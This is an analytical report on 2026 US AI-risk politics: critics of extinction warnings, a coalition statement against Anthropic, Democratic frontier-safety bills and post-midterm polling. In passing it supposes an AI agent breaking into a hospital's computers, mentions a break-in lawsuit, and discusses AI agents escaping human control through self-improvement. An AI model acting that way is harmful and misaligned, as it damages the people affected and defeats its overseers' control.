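Huang was more careful than either of them. He praised Coxon's "great courage" and said a company should pause or pace its work if it felt out of control, which is close to what the safety camp had asked for in 2023. But he dismissed predictions that the world would end as "not grounded in science". A few days earlier, he had suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business because creating a problem is a good way to create demand. Ethics scholars had been making a similar argument about the AI companies for three years.

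### What the critics of the warnings said

Timnit Gebru gave the ethics camp's best-known response, first to WIRED on 11 September and then on the news programme Democracy Now! on 1 October, two days after the companies signed their voluntary accord with Trump. In her view, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems" but prefer to market them as superintelligent (Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026)). She accused them of lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws, and called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

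Fear of superintelligence could help a company avoid liability. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers would know roughly what to do if everyone treated the agent as a defective product. But if it were seen as an early sign of superintelligence, politicians might instead set up an expert committee on alignment, and many of the available experts would work for the company that built the agent. Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), Truthout's version of Gebru's interview, links to an op-ed in which the computer scientist Talia Ringer warned against letting companies "launder responsibility for tools they created".

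In a November interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru said more about motives, pointing to the defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted and to their coming initial public offerings. She read the warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She also recalled asking Musk in 2015 why he didn't regard climate change as the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could.

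Other critics revived the 2023 charge of distraction with new examples. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, complained that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI in warfare while executives get rich. Ball was more interested in who counts as an expert. He thought journalists had barely examined Coxon's and Hubinger's claims because they assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. He quoted Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

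Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, fits neither camp. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he first defended Coxon against people, apparently on the right, who were attacking his character. Some had spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, and one thread presented him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Marcus also thought it absurd to call Coxon an entry-level employee, given his two years on a technical team at OpenAI. He valued Coxon's posts as testimony about what people inside the companies believe.

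But Marcus did not accept the forecast. He argued that even if a machine were superintelligent and wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how that leads to the death of every human being, and he had never seen a sophisticated explanation. Safety advocates often reply that a chess novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can still predict who will win. That is a fair argument that humans could lose control, but it gives weaker support to the claim Marcus was disputing, that everybody dies. A disaster well short of extinction could still justify most of what the safety camp asks for.

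Marcus also believes that a decade of such talk has mainly made the leading laboratories richer and more powerful, because investors respond to each new alarm by investing billions more. He does not show that the alarms caused the investment. Critics of the same argument had noted this gap in 2025.

### Why Gebru and Sacks are not allies

Some of Gebru's sentences about the warnings could be mistaken for Sacks's if read out of context. Both reject the prediction of extinction and think powerful people in the industry are using it for their own ends, but they disagree on almost everything that follows from that.

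Gebru's explanation is that companies exaggerate what their products can do to raise money, win contracts and escape lawsuits. Sacks sees a researcher's resignation as part of a political plan to bring about regulation that suits the major players. His explanation resembles Marc Andreessen's argument about bootleggers.

They also want opposite remedies. Gebru wants courts and regulators to apply existing laws, and her institute had joined the campaign against the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Sacks helped build an agenda to remove such legal barriers. They differed most clearly over the accord of September 2026. Sacks praised it as companies accepting responsibility, whereas two days after the signing Gebru described self-regulation as what the companies had been lobbying for all along.

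The underlying dispute is about power. Gebru objects to a few rich men deciding what AI is for, whether they predict doom or abundance. Sacks co-chairs the president's science council, which includes some of those men. Without the extinction warnings, Sacks would face one fewer obstacle, but Gebru would still want to restrain the companies he supports.

Sacks's claim also has a problem that hers does not. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger told an audience of tens of millions that his own employer had no adequate plan. If major players wanted to frighten Washington into helping them, they could have chosen a less damaging message. Some coordination is still possible, since the safety movement is well funded and, as Marcus says, very good at publicity. But outsiders would see much the same thing if several worried colleagues had spoken up in the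 same week without coordinating, and the warnings could still be true even if they were planned.

The events of that autumn partly fit Gebru's account. After weeks of alarm, the companies came away with promises that no law enforces. By then the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face had also briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks, which supports Ball's complaint about who gets to define the danger. However, the companies hardly needed a panic to get self-regulation from this White House, because Trump was calling the danger a hoax and opposed federal legislation. The outcome suited the companies, but that doesn't show that they stoked the fear to get it.

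Gebru's remedy is also closer to the safety camp's approach than her tone suggests. The class action over the Hugging Face break-in relies on an existing law, and a group from that camp helped bring it. She could support the suit without believing that OpenAI's model was becoming a "machine god".

### Can a sincere warning be good marketing?

Coxon anticipated the charge of hype and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The journalist Kelsey Piper and the AI researcher Alex Turner were among those who answered the critics. Between them, they argued that warnings are poor marketing when people lose their jobs over them, and that someone can fear extinction and also oppose autonomous weapons.

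The point about jobs counts strongly against the idea that Coxon was selling something for Anthropic, since he had just given up his position there. It is weaker for people who stayed, such as Amodei, who has warned about catastrophe for years while running one of the companies that would profit most if investors believed in AI's power.

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, avoids the question of whether the warnings are sincere in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the risks can be real but argues that the warnings still work as advertising, "intentional or not", because the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He reasons that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails.

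This is a better argument than the accusation of lying, but it proves less because it concerns only what a warning does for a company's share price, not whether the warning is correct. It probably also applies more to investors than to customers, since a company advertising help with a book club has little reason to mention human extinction. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency.

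The point about weapons answers the charge of distraction by showing that people who worry about superintelligence can also care how armies use AI today. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei objected that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, which is close to Gebru's description of them. But one company's conduct doesn't clear the whole safety camp, and Anthropic had willingly taken a defence contract before the dispute.

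There is also little evidence for the distraction argument in public opinion. The survey experiments of 2024 had found little sign of distraction. Less than two months after Coxon's posts, voters rejected data centres in nearly every ballot measure about them, so they had evidently not forgotten one of the two subjects Lennard feared they would ignore. Lennard may be right about newspapers and legislators, because they have less room for competing stories than voters do, but nobody has measured what the September coverage displaced.

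### Fear of a party label

According to Basu, people inside AI laboratories had a different worry, that warnings about catastrophic risk would be seen as opposition to Trump and that AI safety would become another test of party loyalty. An employee who expects colleagues, customers or officials to hear a safety concern as a political statement may keep it private.

They had some grounds for this. The president had called slowing AI down a political or Chinese project, and strangers online had cast Coxon as a Democratic agent. Also, two of the four main hosts of the "All-In" podcast sat on the president's science council by then, and a third, Chamath Palihapitiya, was among the people mentioned for a new post as AI czar. A White House spokesman replied that Trump had always listened to a variety of experts.

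The label did not fit voters, judging by Trump supporters' answers in the Future of Life Institute's February poll. But researchers seeking federal cooperation have to deal with officials, and the safety camp had more to lose with them than the ethics camp, whose work on discrimination the administration had already branded partisan.

### A joint statement, aimed at a company

Coxon's warning also gave critics of corporate power an argument they could use without settling how likely extinction is. The left-wing magazine Current Affairs published an essay titled *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Readers of Gebru and readers of Hubinger could both accept its premise that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not it ends in extinction, and that ruthless private companies should not have so much power over the future.

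On 18 November, as Anthropic prepared to go public, the Center for AI Safety organised a similar effort, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI that it has called dangerous, while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center presented the signatories as a rare coalition.

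*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's more detailed charges: Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. These charges came from the safety camp and were aimed at the largest known donor to the camp's own election network.

The signatories came from nearly every side of the dispute. Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks signed from the safety side. Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence tests AI systems for bias and other flaws, also signed, as did Émile Torres, a longstanding critic of the safety camp. Marcus signed two months after calling the argument of Soares's book flawed. Other signatories included Joe Allen of Humans First and Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the name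 Beff Jezos. Hendrycks acknowledged that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

The wording made this possible because signatories do not have to believe that AI could escape human control. The text attributes that warning to Anthropic and accuses the company of ignoring it. Safety advocates can take the complaint that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" to mean that the company wanted weaker rules, while accelerationists can take it to mean that the company wanted rules that keep out competitors. The demands include no law or policy, so nobody had to say which reading was right. Gebru and Bender are not on the published list of signatories, although signing would have let them attack Anthropic without conceding anything about superintelligence.

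## Which account of AI's dangers gained most ground among Democrats?

The *MisAnthropic Statement* contained no requests to Congress, which Democrats were about to control. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported that they won both chambers on 3 November, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. Advocates had given them three accounts of AI's dangers: that it discriminates, that it threatens workers, and that it could cause a catastrophe. Catastrophic risk gained the most ground in the bills and leadership plans that followed, though jobs and data centres were easier to campaign on. Discrimination, which Democrats had worked on longest, nearly disappeared from the leadership plans.

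### Three accounts and their bills

Civil rights organisations such as the Leadership Conference want the law to treat a biased program much like a biased employer or landlord. Two Democrats, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Yvette Clarke, sponsored the AI Civil Rights Act, which Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed among federal AI bills in August. The bill would ban algorithms that discriminate, even unintentionally, in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It would also require independent audits of algorithms used for these decisions, both before and after companies start using them. Colorado repealed a weaker law before it took effect, so a stricter national one would probably struggle too.

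The AFL-CIO wants stronger bargaining rights, limits on surveillance at work, and a say for workers in how employers introduce AI. It also wants workers' civil rights protected, so its programme overlaps with that of the civil rights groups. A much more modest bill by the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Data centres are an awkward subject for unions because construction unions want the work, but many households blame the centres for higher electricity bills.

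Safety advocates want outsiders to test frontier models and officials to have the power to stop dangerous ones. Some also want to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human involvement. Their main bill was the bipartisan FRONTIER Act.

Democrats don't have to choose between these programmes, and a few years earlier many saw no need to. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 504 elected county, city and township officials in May and June 2023. About 52% thought auditing hiring software for bias would benefit the country, 76% thought retraining workers would, and 72% thought rules to keep AI "safe, robust, and fair" would. Democrats favoured all three more than Republicans did. But respondents could support every policy in the survey, whereas Congress has little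 time for AI bills and needs Republican votes to pass them.

### Sanders joins two of the accounts

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, first focused on AI's effects on jobs and the concentration of wealth. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They produced the figure partly by asking ChatGPT, so it deserves little weight as a forecast. Sanders proposed a shorter working week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines. In December he called for a national halt to new data centres.

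In February 2026 Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares at the Berkeley offices of their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the meeting as natural for Sanders, because preventing superintelligence also means restraining unaccountable billionaires and their friends in government. It was a bigger change for his hosts, who had for decades regarded persuading the public as a distraction. Many on the left had also disliked safety advocates. A former Biden official had said that the left in Washington thought effective altruists were "the devil".

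Advocates of the labour and safety accounts blame the same executives, but a remedy for one danger may not address the other. Suppose a company builds a model that can do most office work. A tax on automation would direct some of the profits to displaced workers, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone could shut the model down. If the model proved fully controllable in a safety test, the company could be allowed to release it, and just as many people would lose their jobs. The company could also pay the tax and release a model that passed the test but still ranked older job applicants below younger ones.

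A halt to data centres appeals to both groups because it could slow both automation and the race to superintelligence. It does little about discrimination, since the software that screens tenants or job applicants often needs no new data centre. Some ethics scholars, including Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, were unhappy with the direction Sanders was taking.

Sanders met leading safety thinkers, but in North Carolina the safety camp's money went to Valerie Foushee instead of the candidate he had endorsed.

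### The House Democratic AI Commission

Foushee's seat in Congress mattered to lobbyists because she co-chaired the House Democratic AI Commission with Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Ted Lieu of California. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's House leader, had set up the commission in December 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption* says the commission was expected to help set the party's platform on AI.

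ARI, Demand Progress and Public Citizen asked the commission to reject any freeze on state AI laws. They had gathered more than 25,000 petitions. Over 3,000 of these, about 12%, came from the co-chairs' three districts, which make up less than 1% of the House. The organisers had evidently focused on those districts to persuade the co-chairs. ARI's president, Brad Carson, was putting pressure on one co-chair, Foushee, whom his own super PAC had supported.

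Even Carson, whose organisation is close to the safety camp, made his case to Democrats mostly in terms of work, children and household costs, speaking of "safeguards for kids, protections for workers, and limits on data centers". Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress mentioned jobs, chatbots that flirt with children, electricity bills and military targeting. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen also warned about jobs and bills, and asked for protection of "vulnerable communities". None of the three mentioned extinction or named algorithmic discrimination.

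The petitioners also cited a Common Sense Media poll in which 81% of voters agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The poll described AI as risky and fast-moving, and asked only about a ten-year freeze. It is decent evidence that voters opposed the 2025 moratorium, but weak evidence of their views on a narrow clause that replaces state frontier laws with federal ones. In June, though, House Democrats rejected the broader freeze in the Great American AI Act.

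### Did public opinion change after September?

People who argue that catastrophic risk is a poor issue for politicians usually cite a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation. Extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, according to Transformer, which does not give the sample or the exact question. Later polls look more favourable to the safety camp, but their questions were different.

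| Poll | Date and sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation | 2025 | Ranking of concerns about AI | Extinction last |
| Future of Life Institute | 19–20 February 2026; 1,004 likely voters | Whether to prohibit superintelligence until scientists consider it safe and the public supports it | 69% agreed |
| Poll for Alex Bores's new organisation | September 2026; 1,502 registered voters | Which of 13 issues they cared about | AI last |
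| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | Pace of AI, and priorities for government | 64% said AI is developing too fast; about 80% thought human control extremely or very important |
| Poll reported by Mousicos | October 2026; US voters | Whether they opposed companies building superintelligent AI | More than half opposed it |
| NBC News exit poll | November 2026; midterm voters | How much AI and data centres affected their vote for Congress | More than half said a "crucial or major factor" |

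*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported the September poll for Bores a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. AI ranked last among the issues, even though about half the respondents thought it was moving too fast. People can worry about AI and still worry more about prices or health care.

The AP-NORC poll is more useful because it came after the resignation and used a panel chosen at random from the population. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article on the same poll, reports that about eight in ten people wanted the government to protect workers, and about the same share wanted it to keep AI under human control.

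This apparently big change from extinction's last place in the Seismic poll may reflect how the questions were asked, since AP-NORC respondents could call every concern important without ranking them. "Human control" is also much broader than extinction. A respondent might have been thinking of a runaway model, or of a person checking a bank's decision to refuse a loan. The priorities Labow describes don't include preventing discrimination, so the poll cannot show whether that mattered less to people than the other two.

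The October result on superintelligence, reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), doesn't prove a change either. It is lower than February's 69%, but the February question described conditions for lifting a ban, while the October question asked about companies building the technology.

*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites the exit poll as a reason for the Senate to make AI a priority. The poll's question combined AI with data centres, so it counted voters angry about electricity bills together with those who feared superintelligence. The poll does suggest that the subject had become more important to voters, though an issue usually looks more important when voters are asked about it alone than when it is one of 13 on a list.

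The polls since September therefore show wide support for slowing and controlling AI, but they don't show that concern about extinction had overtaken concern about jobs. They also show no clear advantage for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% the Republican Party, a difference within the margin of error, while 39% trusted neither.

### What the midterms gave Democrats

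Politicians and journalists disagreed about how much AI contributed to the victory. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the wins at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not the election as a whole. Smith (2026) agrees in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main campaign issue.

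The candidates who campaigned on AI mostly talked about data centres. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, gives two examples. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers". Prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran also hurt Republicans. Voters therefore gave Democrats a fairly clear mandate on data centres but a much vaguer one on frontier models.

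Hashim expected the new Democratic majority in the Senate to hold up to 56 seats. Most bills there need 60 votes, so Democrats would still have to win over at least four Republicans. Trump can also veto anything they pass, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Even at the top of Hashim's range, with 56 senators and 261 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

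These numbers favour bills on catastrophic risk over bills on civil rights. Republicans have sponsored frontier bills, and the White House brokered promises on frontier safety in September. But Trump has tried to abolish disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that the AI Civil Rights Act relies on, so it is hard to imagine him signing that bill. Labour bills are somewhere in between. Hawley has shown that a Republican can support reporting on AI layoffs, but stronger bargaining rights would be much harder to pass.

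### Two House plans

On 19 November the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require frontier companies to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would also create emergency powers to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy also wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

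A federal floor would remove most of the conflict that the Great American AI Act caused between the camps. Safety advocates would get national rules without anyone having to give up state laws on hiring or housing. But companies would not get the single national standard they wanted, so they would lose one of their main reasons to support a federal bill.

Lori Trahan outlined the other plan, a revised FRONTIER Act, on 1 December. The new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, make developers report near misses as well as incidents, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model. Trahan (2026) said in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that she was also updating the bill to address recursive self-improvement. Her July version would have displaced the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.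 She now defended state laws as a blueprint for building public trust, which should make it easier for her to accept a bill that leaves the stronger ones in place.

Trahan called strong safety and transparency rules "table stakes", meaning the minimum for a serious bill. She also wrote that people want to know whether they will still have a job in five years and who is responsible if an AI agent hurts them. But she put a law on catastrophic risk first.

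### The contest in the Senate

AI also became an issue in the race to lead the new Senate majority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced on 12 November that he would challenge Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader. A week later John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both, asking for a plan on "affordability, accountability, and AI safety".

The letter published by the Office of Sen. Hickenlooper (2026) begins with familiar economic worries about young people losing entry-level jobs, families facing higher energy bills, and data centres leaving farmers short of water. It then turns to experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident, and most of Hickenlooper's proposals address that danger. He asks for outside evaluation of AI companies and measures against cyber and biological risks, and wants the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement. He also asks for rules to hold companies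 accountable and policies to promote competition, but proposes nothing specific for young people looking for work. The letter does not mention discrimination, although his state had repealed its law on the subject in May.

Van Hollen's reply gave more attention to labour. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes a programme with compulsory independent evaluations, liability for developers, a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control, workplace protections, and measures on the cost of data centres. Van Hollen has also called for action on privacy and introduced a bill to help long-term unemployed people find work. Giella's account of the plan does not mention civil rights or discrimination. Schumer's spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation on risks to national security, workers and consumers, naming them in that order.

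They also differed over who should write the legislation. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had called for a bipartisan Senate select committee on AI in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*), and Hickenlooper supported a similar idea. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers, while Schumer was working with the incoming chairs of the existing committees. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress favours a joint committee because of the danger of automated AI research. The center is one of the best-known Democratic think tanks, so its argument is a sign of how far safety concerns had spread in the party.

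A new committee could change which dangers get attention. The Senate already has committees for labour and for civil rights law, but none whose main subject is a model escaping human control. An AI committee would probably spend much of its time on that, while labour and civil rights stayed with their existing committees. Sanders, the ranking member of the labour committee, nevertheless supports Van Hollen, so he evidently doesn't see a joint committee as a threat to workers.

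Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, care more about whether the public can watch. They object to the closed meetings on AI that Schumer held in 2023, when he last led a majority. Open hearings would especially help civil rights groups, because a group with few allies among the negotiators can still put its evidence on the public record. Giella reported that by 23 November, 16 senators supported Schumer, six supported Van Hollen, and most were undecided.

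### McCoy and Leicht on a mass movement

Safety advocates disagree about whether to ally with the movements against data centres and job losses. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks they have no choice. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another and that organised constituencies will decide what the law contains. He thinks safety advocates can never match the industry's money unless they join groups that have power of their own. He regards lost jobs, surveillance and data centres as "symptoms" of billionaires having too much power and no guardrails, a problem that safety advocates also want to fix.

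The commentator Anton Leicht expects such a movement to lose its most important demand. If AI safety becomes an "omnicause" that covers everyone's grievances, negotiators can satisfy most of its supporters without addressing catastrophic risk. He also doubts that proposals that draw crowds, such as data-centre moratoriums, make good policy. He thinks the safety camp's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both.

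McCoy is probably right that the threat of extinction alone will not draw large protests. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, in a city where many people work on AI. But a larger crowd would not necessarily win better frontier rules, because the voters who rejected data centres in November did not vote on model testing.

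The plans that Democrats published after the election give both men some support. Leicht feared that catastrophic risk would drop out, but so far the opposite has happened. The reasons Democrats gave also fit his belief in experts. Hickenlooper and Beyer both cited experts' warnings, and Beyer also cited recent AI incidents. Yet the FRONTIER Act had impressed many experts in July and then stalled. Stronger frontier rules became likely only after an election in which anger about data centres and the cost of living helped change who controls Congress. That is closer to McCoy's account of how laws get made.

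The best test of the two views will be what a law says and who defends each part of it. McCoy's view would be supported if unions and child-safety groups made frontier testing one of their own conditions, and if legislators who had campaigned on jobs or data centres refused to trade it away. Leicht's would be supported if a bill began with compulsory evaluations and ended with layoff reports, help with electricity bills and voluntary tests, while the safety camp's partners celebrated. It would also be supported if strong frontier rules passed mainly on expert advice, with little pressure from any movement.

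Trump could make the result harder to interpret by threatening to veto whichever part he disliked most. If testing were dropped for that reason, it wouldn't show that a broad coalition had abandoned it. Better evidence would be how the unions and child-safety groups responded when negotiators offered them everything except testing.
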